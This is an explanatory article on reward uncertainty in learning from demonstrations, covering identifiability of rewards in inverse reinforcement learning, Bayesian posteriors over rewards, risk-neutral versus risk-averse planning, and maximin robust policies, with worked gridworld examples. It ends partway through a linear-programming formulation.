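# Reward uncertainty and risk-averse policies in learning from demonstrations

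## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what stays uncertain

Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, trains an agent, such as a robot or a driving system, by having it observe someone who does the task well. It is useful when nobody can write down precisely what the agent should aim for. Some methods copy the demonstrator's actions directly. Others use the actions to infer what the demonstrator wants, express this as a reward function (a rule that scores each situation and action), and then work out the behaviour that scores best. The demonstrations rarely settle which reward function is right, because many fit the same demonstrations but can give very different scores in a situation the demonstrator never met. A risk-averse policy is a way of behaving that gives up some reward under the more likely reward functions to avoid a very bad result under the others.

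Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two cases. In one, an autonomous car detects an unfamiliar object in the road. In the other, a robot vacuum cleaner encounters a floor pattern it has never seen. Nothing in the training demonstrations bears on the object or the pattern. A wrong guess by the car could kill someone, so Brown and colleagues want it to treat the object as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. A wrong guess by the vacuum cleaner would do little harm, and it would be less useful if it avoided every unfamiliar floor. The demonstrations therefore don't determine how cautious a robot should be, because that depends on the application.

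### Policies, occupancies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each state and action. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, scales a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. A policy π is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action in each state.

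Once somebody fixes the policy and the starting state, the process runs itself, and one can ask how often the agent will find itself in state s taking action a. The discounted answer is the occupancy of that pair:

u(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ],

where 1(·) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The return of the policy under a given reward function is occupancy times reward, summed over all pairs:

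ρ(π, r) = Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a).

Occupancy depends on the policy and on how the world works, whereas the reward depends on what the demonstrator cares about. If the agent knows how the world works and is unsure only about the reward r, the return is a linear function of the uncertain quantity.

A table with a separate reward for each state and action is unwieldy in any large task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and w is the unknown weights. The return is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's discounted count of each feature. Suppose a robot crosses two white tiles and then a red one before leaving the room, with γ = 0.95. Its count is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 for white and 0.9025 for red.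 If the reward is −1 for a white tile and −11 for a red one, the return is −1.95 − 9.93, or about −11.9.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that observed behaviour serves, the reverse of ordinary planning, which derives a policy from a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for doing this. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman had already asked whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the objective function it was minimising, and economists later worked on the closely related problem of estimating people's preferences from their choices. Unlike an agent that only copies actions, an agent that recovers the reward can plan in states where it has no action to copy, but those are also the states where mistakes about the reward do harm.

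### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Different rewards can lead an optimal demonstrator to act the same way. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. In a task with an exit, after which all rewards are zero, the constant can change the ranking, because the agent receives it only until it exits. In any task, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the same.

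A less obvious change is potential shaping. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at the exit if there is one, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. When these additions are discounted and summed along a path, the terms for every state after the first cancel. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. For example, a reward for arriving home and a reward that gives a little for each step towards home can produce identical behaviour. Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that positive scaling and shaping always preserve the best policy, and that any other change may fail to preserve it in some environment.

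Demonstrations usually come from a single environment, though, and there the freedom is wider. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe it exactly. Take any function Ψ from states to numbers and treat it as the value of being in each state. A reward function r′ then fits the optimal demonstrator whenever

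The expectation E[ r′ + γΨ(s′) ] equals Ψ(s) for the actions that the demonstrator takes in s and is less than Ψ(s) for all other actions.

The inequality does not limit how much worse a rejected action can be than the chosen one. A driver who never mounts the pavement behaves the same way whether doing so would scratch a wheel or kill someone. Even this result assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes each action when several are equally good. Without that assumption, a constant reward also fits the data, because it makes every action optimal.

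Real demonstrators make mistakes, which turns out to help. If people take slightly worse actions fairly often and much worse actions rarely, the frequencies carry information about the size of the differences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so takes every action with some positive probability. Write β for the demonstrator's rationality, with a high β meaning few mistakes. For a known policy π and any function v at all, Cao and colleagues show that the reward function

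r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

makes exactly that policy optimal, and that v is then the value function that goes with it. The logarithm is the part that behaviour reveals. The remainder is potential shaping, with v free to take any value in each state. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions the reward function consists of 400 numbers; the policy supplies 3 independent probabilities per state, or 300 in all; 100 numbers stay open, one for each state. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that a choice reflects the immediate reward and the prospects it opens up, mixed together, so that an observer cannot separate the two.

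Several kinds of additional knowledge would distinguish between these reward functions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing policies for the same reward under two different discount rates, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, determines the reward up to a constant. If the environments are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated policy turn into large errors in the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an alternative result from van der Laan and colleagues that the reward is exactly identified if one knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This could be enough because it adds one equation per state, and there was one free number per state.

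Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how the structure of the environment affects which rewards an observer can recover. They study the same kind of randomising demonstrator over a fixed number of steps. They show that in a deterministic environment, an observer can always recover how the demonstrator values whole trajectories, up to a constant. If every state-action pair is also reachable from every other, the observer can recover the reward of each state and action, given enough steps, exactly when the lengths of the environment's loops have no common divisor greater than one. This condition fails, for example, when the agent must alternate between two groups of states. One can then add c to every reward in one group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other, and the changes cancel over each pair of steps. Letting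 the agent stay put in a single state breaks the alternation, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can sit still.

Random transitions can make a reward impossible to learn, however many demonstrations there are. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to a uniformly random next state. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest, the demonstrator cannot steer towards it, and so behaves the same as if all states were equal.

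These theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy in every state and the right value of β, so they don't show that the ambiguity is nearly solved. Demonstrations cover only some states. For an optimal demonstrator, Skalse and colleagues find that the reward in unvisited states is almost entirely free. It can be arbitrarily low, but not high enough to make leaving the demonstrated path attractive. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld of white and red cells, where the rewards of both colours are unknown and the exit is in the bottom right corner. The agent sees one demonstration, which keeps to white cells and leaves. This is some evidence that red is worse than white and that leaving is good, but it doesn't show what the agent should do if it starts in the top right, where the demonstrator never went and where the shortest way out crosses red.

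As Skalse and colleagues note, ambiguity in the reward does not matter if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy, because the agent can then pick any of them. They find that this holds for most sources of data when the agent will act in the environment where it learned. It can fail when the environment changes. If rewards may depend on the state that an action leads to, then wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a learned reward can take any value and still fit the old data perfectly. The formula of Cao and colleagues suggests that something similar can happen with simpler rewards. Its term E[v(s′)] is an average over the old environment's next states, so in a new environment it no longer cancels, and shaping that was harmless becomes an arbitrary addition to the reward.

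Limited data adds to this uncertainty. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note that several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and that the demonstrations are in fact limited. They add that real-world applications of inverse reinforcement learning, including route planning in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, have generally learned a single best-fitting reward function, which discards both kinds of uncertainty.

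### From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

The alternative is to keep every candidate reward and assign each a probability. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for this with a small example. An expert keeps returning to a state s₁, from which the preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to two other states, s₂ and s₃, with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s₁ itself, but could equally value s₂ or s₃ and return to s₁ only to reach them. Choosing one explanation would be arbitrary, so Ramachandran and Amir computed a probability distribution over all of them.

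They need a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward function would act. For a reward hypothesis r, let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Boltzmann model makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ), so that the probability of the whole set of demonstrations D is

P(D | r) = Π exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

a product over the observed state-action pairs, with the sum in the denominator running over all actions b available in s. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection. The product form rests on two assumptions that Ramachandran and Amir spell out: the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and is not experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood into a posterior,

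P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) · P(r),

where the prior P(r) holds whatever the agent believed beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over a bounded range when nothing is known, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and one with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few definite goals. Each evaluation of the likelihood calls for the optimal Q-values of one hypothesis, and hence for the solution of a planning problem, so in practice the agent works with an approximation to the posterior, often a sample. Brown and colleagues draw 2,000 reward functions for their gridworld, with β = 10.

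This example shows what such a posterior does and does not contain. A demonstrator comes to a fork where both branches lead to the same place, one over a white tile and the other over a red tile. The red branch is worth 0, 10 or 100 less than the white one, and the agent initially considers these three shortfalls equally likely. With β = 1 and a shortfall of d, the Boltzmann model gives the demonstrator a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of choosing white. The agent sees the demonstrator avoid the red tile every time.

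| Shortfall of the red tile | Prior | Probability of avoiding it once | Posterior after one avoidance | Posterior after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.99995 | 0.400 | 0.492 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 1.00000 | 0.400 | 0.492 |

Five observations nearly rule out the hypothesis that red is harmless, but they give almost no evidence about whether it is bad or terrible, because a competent demonstrator avoids both practically every time. It would take about 15,000 consecutive avoidances to double the odds of a shortfall of 100 relative to one of 10. After only five, those odds are still essentially the ones in the prior. If the agent started out thinking a shortfall of 10 was fifty times as likely as one of 100, it would still think so.

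The result depends on β. With β = 0.1, the same five avoidances give posterior probabilities of 0.025, 0.168 and 0.806, which is strong evidence for the worst case. A careless demonstrator would have stepped on a mildly bad tile now and then, so a perfect record suggests that the tile is very bad. However, only the product of β and the shortfall enters the formula, so an observer who knows neither cannot tell whether the demonstrator was careless and the tile very bad, or the demonstrator was careful and the tile only mildly bad. Brown and colleagues fix the scale by convention, sampling only weight vectors of length one. This choice is common and reasonable, but it means that no feature can have a weight below −1, which limits in advance how bad an unknown feature can be.

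### Epistemic risk

Suppose the agent has to leave the room from a corner where it has seen no demonstration. The short route crosses two white tiles and then a red one, and the long route crosses six white tiles. A white tile gives a reward of −1 under all three hypotheses, while a red tile gives −1, −11 or −101, depending on the hypothesis. As before, γ is 0.95. The choice of route determines the occupancies, and each reward hypothesis converts them into a return. For the short route, the returns are −2.9, −11.9 and −93.1, with posterior probabilities 0.015, 0.492 and 0.492 from the table. For the long route, the return is −5.3 in all three cases.

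A fixed policy and a posterior over rewards thus give a probability distribution of returns. Brown and colleagues display it for the policies in their gridworld by computing each policy's return under every reward function in the posterior sample and sorting the results from worst to best. The spread of the distribution is the policy's epistemic risk, the risk of a bad outcome that comes from not knowing the true reward function. With linear features, the variance is μᵀΣμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights under the posterior. An agent can reduce the variance by learning more, for instance by asking someone about red tiles, which shrinks Σ. It can also change μ by choosing a route that spends little time on features whose weights are uncertain. The long route does this, but its return is slightly worse if red turns out to be harmless. Variance is a crude summary of a lopsided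 distribution like that of the short route, which is one reason later sections use measures of the bad tail, such as conditional value at risk.

### Aleatoric risk, and copying a demonstrator's caution

Another sort of risk would remain even if the agent knew the reward function perfectly, because tiles can be slippery and other drivers can brake without warning. This risk, which comes from chance in the world, is called aleatoric, and no information about the demonstrator's wishes reduces it. The return as defined above already averages over this chance, so a distribution of returns across the posterior contains only epistemic risk.

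Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in two formulas. Their agent is unsure about the whole decision process, transition probabilities included, and holds a probability P(m) for each candidate model m. Let G be the total reward that the agent actually collects in one run, and let U be a utility function that rises ever more slowly, so that losses hurt more than equal gains please. The agent can maximise

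Σ P(m) · E[ U(G) | m ] or Σ P(m) · U( E[ G | m ] ).

In the formula on the left, U acts on the outcome of a single run. On the right, it acts on the average outcome under each model. Take U to be the square root and compare two gambles. The first pays 0 or 20 on the toss of a coin that the agent knows is fair. The second pays a fixed amount, which is 0 under one model and 20 under an equally likely alternative. The left-hand formula gives 2.24 for both gambles. The right-hand formula gives 3.16 for the first, the same as for a certain 10, and 2.24 for the second. The right-hand formula therefore penalises only uncertainty about the model, while the left-hand formula also penalises chance, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive to chance alone. They consider the right-hand, epistemic version more relevant to autonomous driving because, they argue, the systems involved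 are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

Risk also enters learning from demonstrations in risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), by Santara and colleagues, the risk-sensitive version of generative adversarial imitation learning by Lacotte and colleagues, and the risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning of Majumdar and colleagues. According to Brown and colleagues, these methods assume that the demonstrator is averse to risk and try to produce a policy with the same attitude, so they deal mainly with aleatoric risk rather than uncertainty about the reward. A driver who keeps a long distance from the car in front is guarding against its sudden braking, and a learner may well want to copy that habit. But the driver knows what he or she wants. Similarly, someone who knows that the red tiles are merely ugly will walk across them, and someone who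 knows that they are hot will go around, so neither needs to hedge between the two possibilities. A learner that doesn't know which is true has reason to hedge, but it can't learn how much from a person who never needed to. If it takes its own uncertainty into account, it may end up more careful than the person it learned from, which Brown and colleagues count as an advantage.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) uses more similar terms, since it also infers a distribution over rewards and applies risk measures to the resulting returns. But its distribution describes a reward that is itself random. A robot hand that grips a fragile object the same way twice may get different results, and the dopamine signals that seem to act as rewards in an animal's brain vary from trial to trial. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as Wu and colleagues observe, assumes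 a fixed reward function and expresses uncertainty about what it is. More data can reduce that uncertainty, but not the randomness of a reward. A single reliable answer about the reward for a red tile would reduce the three hypotheses in the table to one, whereas further recordings of the animal would only give a better estimate of how much its dopamine signal varies.

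## Why maximising expected reward ignores the uncertainty

An agent with a posterior over reward functions can choose the policy with the highest return averaged over that posterior, which is the obvious rule. This risk-neutral policy can look quite careful, but the agent uses only the average of the posterior and ignores the rest. In the room with the red tile, nearly half of the posterior is on the hypothesis that red is worth −101. The short route therefore has an average return of about −52, and the agent takes the long route, which has a return of −5.3. If red were worth either −1 or −101, a risk-neutral agent would take the long route as soon as the probability of −101 passed just 2.7%.

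### The average return is the return of the average reward

Write r̄(s, a) for the mean reward, the average of r(s, a) over the posterior. For any fixed policy π,

Σᵣ P(r | D) · ρ(π, r) = Σᵣ P(r | D) · Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a)

= Σ u(s, a) · Σᵣ P(r | D) · r(s, a)

= ρ(π, r̄).

The first line substitutes the definition of return. The second swaps the order of the two sums, which is valid because the occupancies u are the same under every reward hypothesis. The inner sum is then r̄. Since this holds for every policy, the policy with the highest average return is the best policy for r̄, so a risk-neutral planner behaves as if it were certain that r̄ was the true reward.

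Ramachandran and Amir proved this in terms of losses, where a policy's loss is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward. The best achievable return under each hypothesis does not depend on what the agent does, so the policy that minimises the average loss also maximises the average return. A search against thousands of reward hypotheses therefore becomes one ordinary planning problem, which saves a great deal of computation.

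The theorem is stated too broadly. It covers every p-norm of the losses across starting states, but the proof works for the plain sum (p = 1) and not for p = 2, where large losses count for more. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses and two starting states. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward loses 10 and 0 in the two states under the first hypothesis, and 0 and 100 under the second. An alternative policy loses nothing under the first and 12 and 100 under the second. With summed losses, the mean-reward policy has the lower average, 55 against 56. With the 2-norm, the alternative does, 50.4 against 55. The equivalence requires the averaged quantity to be linear in the returns, and risk-averse criteria work by making it nonlinear.

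The mean reward may not match any of the hypotheses. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and values the right drink at 10, the wrong one at 0, and hot chocolate at 6 either way. A risk-neutral robot brings hot chocolate, because tea and coffee each have an expected value of only 5. It would do the same for someone known to value tea and coffee at 5 each, so it isn't hedging against its uncertainty.

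Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered the same equivalence in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a robot receives a reward function that a designer wrote for a set of training environments and treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. If those environments contained no lava, the robot's posterior leaves the reward for lava uncertain. Maximising expected reward, they note, would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", so they plan for the worst of a sample of rewards instead. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, build a similar posterior from reward functions that people tune separately for each environment. They plan with its mean because this is simple, and acknowledge that it disregards the uncertainty. Compared with tuning one reward function for all the environments at once,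 their method took people 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting behaviour's shortfall from the optimum in new environments was 69.8% smaller. However, they did not compare the mean with a risk-averse planner, so the study can't show what was lost by ignoring the uncertainty.

### Two unknown tiles

Suppose an agent can either cross a tile it has never seen or go round it, and going round is worth 0. The table lists three beliefs the agent could have about the tile.

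| Reward for crossing | Mean | Standard deviation | Most probable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 for certain | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| +1 with probability 0.9, −8 with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| +1 with probability 0.99, −89 with probability 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 1 |

The risk-neutral planner crosses in all three cases, since crossing raises its expected reward by 0.1 in each. Similarly, in a factory model by Brown and colleagues, the cost of leaving an ageing machine alone is uncertain, and the cost distribution has a longer tail for older machines. The risk-neutral policy never replaces any parts, because doing nothing costs less on average.

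Bajgar and colleagues work through an example in which an algorithm learns the posterior from a demonstration. Their small gridworld has its exit in the top right corner. The agent knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except for the one in the middle of the right-hand side. Its prior for that tile's reward is normal, with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. Movement is deterministic, γ is 0.8 and β is 1. The agent sees one demonstration and then must act from the bottom right corner, where the unknown tile lies on the direct route to the exit. The demonstration is consistent with either route being better. When the agent plans with the mean reward, it values going up through the unknown tile at 8.0 and going left around it at 5.2, so it goes up. When Bajgar and colleagues score actions by the posterior mean minus two standard deviations, the value of going up drops to 2.7 and the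 agent goes left instead.

The result does not depend much on the choice of two standard deviations. The value of cutting through falls by about 2.65 for each standard deviation subtracted, so subtracting a little more than one would already have changed the route. The example shows that the same posterior can support either route, depending on the agent's attitude to risk. It does not establish that going round is better.

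### Planning with the most probable reward

Some methods plan with the single most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of the mean. For the two uncertain tiles, an agent using this estimate acts as if crossing were worth +1. It would still cross if the bad value were −1,000 with probability 0.1, even though the mean would then be about −99 and a risk-neutral agent would stay away. The MAP estimate thus loses even the information about the bad tail that the mean keeps. Ramachandran and Amir also observe that posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning typically have several peaks, so the highest one represents the distribution poorly.

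Choi and Kim point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the posterior mean averages over many reward functions that conflict with the demonstrations, and can lead to behaviour that conflicts with them too. In their example, five states form a chain with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator always tries to move right. The agent sees the demonstrator's action in every state and knows everything except the two end rewards, which it assumes lie between 0 and 1. If it plans with the posterior mean, it stays at the left end when it starts there, whereas with the MAP estimate it copies the demonstrator. This is partly due to the prior, which Choi and Kim centre on the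 true rewards but give a variance of 1. The prior is therefore almost flat between 0 and 1, and before any demonstration the mean rewards are about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right.

In Choi and Kim's larger tests, on a 24 by 24 grid with 36 unknown weights, the MAP policy fell 0.16 short of the optimal return and the mean-reward policy 2.21 short. With 144 weights, the shortfalls were similar, at 0.45 for the MAP policy and 0.54 for the mean-reward policy. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it applies to the exact posterior mean and to the average over possible true rewards, and it assumes that the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right. Choi and Kim averaged over only ten sets of demonstrations, and their sampler may not have had time to find the mean accurately. In Ramachandran and Amir's tests, on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the mean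 did clearly better than Ng and Russell's early algorithm, which they show to be a MAP estimate when the demonstrator is optimal and the agent knows the whole policy. Their test demonstrators were imperfect, so this isn't an exact comparison of the mean with a MAP estimate either.

### When the agent can still learn

The proof relies on occupancies being the same under every hypothesis. This fails if the agent will learn about the reward along the way and can change course, because where it goes then depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent will be told the unknown tile's reward before it has to choose. In the second row of the table, it crosses with probability 0.9, gaining 1, and otherwise goes round, for an average of 0.9 instead of 0.1. In the third row, the average is 0.99. If the agent were already certain that the reward was 0.1, being told would not raise the average.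 The three beliefs that a risk-neutral agent could not tell apart now have different values, even without risk aversion.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives the general result, which goes back to Howard in 1966. If asking changes only the agent's information, and not the available actions or their rewards, the best average return after an answer is at least as high as the best average return before it. An agent gains nothing from asking if it would act the same way whatever the answer. The discussion below concerns an agent that must act on its current posterior.

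### The case for risk neutrality

Decision theorists have long defended planning with the mean. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. These numbers, called utilities, come from the person's choices between gambles. Suppose going round has a utility of 0 and a harmless crossing has a utility of 1. A utility of −8 for the harmful tile then means that the person is indifferent between going round and crossing with a one in nine chance of harm. Someone more fearful, who would accept a chance of at most 1%, has a utility of −99 for the same tile. Because the utility already includes the person's attitude to risk, an agent that also penalises a large spread counts the risk twice. It might refuse to cross when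 the utility is −8 and the chance of harm is 10%, although the person would cross.

Penalising spread can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent either to the tile in the second row of the table or past an object that it cannot avoid, worth +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. The agent scores whole plans by mean return minus two standard deviations across the reward hypotheses. Before the toss, planning to cross the tile adds 0.05 to the mean and only about 0.002 to the standard deviation, which is dominated by uncertainty about the object. The agent therefore plans to cross. If the coin sends it to the tile, crossing then adds 0.1 to the mean and 2.7 to the standard deviation, so the agent goes round, even though it has learned nothing new about the tile. A risk-neutral agent never has this problem, because crossing raises its expected return both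 before and after the toss.

The same reasoning may apply when the uncertainty is about values. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that someone who is unsure what is morally valuable should, when possible, maximise the expected worth of the choice. An agent unsure of a person's reward function is in a comparable position. Risk neutrality is more often defended on the grounds that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, but that argument is weaker here. If one kind of unknown tile is harmful, it is harmful every time, so crossing such tiles repeatedly does not average out the risk.

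### How far the replies go

The double-counting argument assumes that the learned rewards are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but often they are not. In a deterministic gridworld, the demonstrator never chooses between gambles, and the Boltzmann model infers the size of a reward difference from how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. That frequency doesn't reveal what risks the person would accept. The demonstrator's choice of path between slippery tiles gives more evidence of this. The problem is therefore a reason to use a better reward model, which the agent could learn from choices that involve chance. Without one, a risk penalty amounts to a guess at the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which the data don't show.

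Some philosophers reject the premise that utilities capture every reasonable attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected-utility theory. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about features of the whole gamble, such as its worst possible outcome. If she is right, risk aversion over rewards can be justified in itself. But her theory permits this attitude without requiring it, so an agent acting for someone else would need to know that the person has it.

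Rewards under different hypotheses may also lack a common scale. Multiplying one hypothesis's rewards by 10 doesn't change the behaviour it recommends, but it turns −8 into −80 and lowers the mean from 0.1 to −7.1. MacAskill and Ord's proviso, "when it is possible to do so", matters in such cases. Risk aversion doesn't help, because the same arbitrary factor determines which hypothesis looks worst. The remedy is again a better reward model, with a defensible common scale.

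The tail of the posterior may also be unreliable. In the third row of the table, the mean turns negative once the probability of −89 exceeds 1.11%. An error of little more than a tenth of a percentage point would reverse the decision, and demonstrations seldom determine such a small probability that precisely. Errors in the tail can also make an option look too good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, good or bad, dominate expected value. A one in a thousand chance that the tile is worth +10,000 adds 10 to its mean, enough to outweigh a near-certainty of mild harm. These problems are reasons to improve the posterior. A penalty on spread relies on the same doubtful tail, although it may leave a useful margin when the agent has underestimated a danger. The penalty can also make the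 agent miss benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids unfamiliar things like lava and would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

A risk-neutral agent can already take irreversible losses into account, so these losses alone don't justify risk aversion. If a robot would earn 1 at every step indefinitely, destroying itself loses a return of 20 (with γ = 0.95), and the expected return includes this full loss if the reward model covers those later steps. An irreversible act also gives up the chance to learn more first. If the agent expects to learn the tile's value one step from now, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, against 0.1 for crossing at once. A planner built on the assumption that the agent will never learn anything leaves out the value of waiting. A penalty for risk may then bring the planner closer to the right behaviour, but correcting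 the assumption would fix the error without risk aversion.

The last reply is harder to accommodate. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson distinguishes choices under risk, where people know the probabilities or can suitably act as if they did, from choices under uncertainty, where they have only their own degrees of belief. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision-maker without a single well-founded probability distribution may keep a set of them and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose the agent can justify only that the probability of the −8 tile is between 0.05 and 0.2. The mean reward for crossing is then between −0.8 and 0.55, and under their rule the agent goes round. If it knew the probability was 0.1, it would cross under the same rule, because the rule penalises not knowing the probability rather than the spread of rewards.

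Such a rule suits reward learning because a competent demonstrator's choices barely shift the odds between a bad tile and a terrible one, so people with different priors will go on disagreeing about them. A Bayesian can answer that the agent should weight the competing distributions, average them into one posterior, and be risk-neutral again. That is reasonable if something supports the weights. If nothing does, caution is justified even with a good reward model, and how much caution depends on how wide a set of distributions the agent admits. An agent that admits every distribution over its reward hypotheses judges each policy by the reward function under which that policy does worst.

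## Planning for the worst reward consistent with the demonstrations

An average can never be lower than the lowest number that goes into it, which is why the probabilities drop out when an agent admits every distribution over its reward hypotheses. Write 𝓡 for the set of reward functions that the agent takes seriously. The agent then solves

max over π of [ min over r in 𝓡 of ρ(π, r) ],

and the solution is the maximin policy. In the room with the red tile, the short route has a worst-case return of −93.1 and the long route −5.3, so the maximin policy takes the long route. It would do so even if the agent gave the −101 hypothesis a probability of one in a million, whereas a risk-neutral agent needs 2.7%.

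The problem can be treated as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the reward function in 𝓡 that minimises its return. Without assuming that the demonstrator is hostile, this guarantees that an agent playing optimally gets a return of at least the value of the game if the true reward function is in 𝓡. The set 𝓡 must be bounded because, in a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, and the adversary could otherwise push every policy's return down to minus infinity.

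### A game over feature weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, take over Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. They require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. The adversary can therefore decide which features matter most, but cannot turn a good feature into a bad one. The agent maximises the lowest value of

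w · μ(π) − w · μ_E,

where μ_E is the demonstrator's discounted feature counts, so it measures its return against the demonstrator's. The adversary's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the agent compares worst. Since the agent could always match the demonstrator and score zero, the value of the game, v\*, is never negative. If it is positive, some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature at once.

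Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), begins with equal weights on the features. In each round it solves an ordinary planning problem for the current weights, then shrinks each weight, more strongly for features on which the new policy did well. This shifts the emphasis to features the policy neglected. After T rounds the agent picks one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout. With enough demonstrations, its return is very probably at least the demonstrator's plus v\* minus a tolerance ε. If planning is exact, 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) rounds suffice, where k is the number of features and ε′ = ε/3. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is about 4,450 rounds with three features and about 32,400 with 3,000, roughly seven times as many.

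Syed and Schapire tried MWAL on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding other cars and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which matches the demonstrator's feature counts, reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while MWAL kept the speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Given these demonstrations, MWAL drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. A version with no demonstrator, which sets μ_E to zero and so solves the plain maximin problem, drove the same way.

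That last result suggests that the improvement comes from the designer having already told the agent that speed is good and collisions are bad. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, as Syed and Schapire recommend, but doing this for every feature forces v\* to zero, and the agent goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

### The linear programme

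A year after MWAL, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced its many rounds with a single optimisation over occupancies. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the version for plain returns. For a finite list of reward hypotheses r₁, …, r_K, and with p₀(s) for the probability of starting in state s, the agent chooses a number t and the occupancies u to

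maximise t, subject to

t ≤ Σ u(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) for every hypothesis i,

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) · u(s′, a) for every state s, where the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a,

u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

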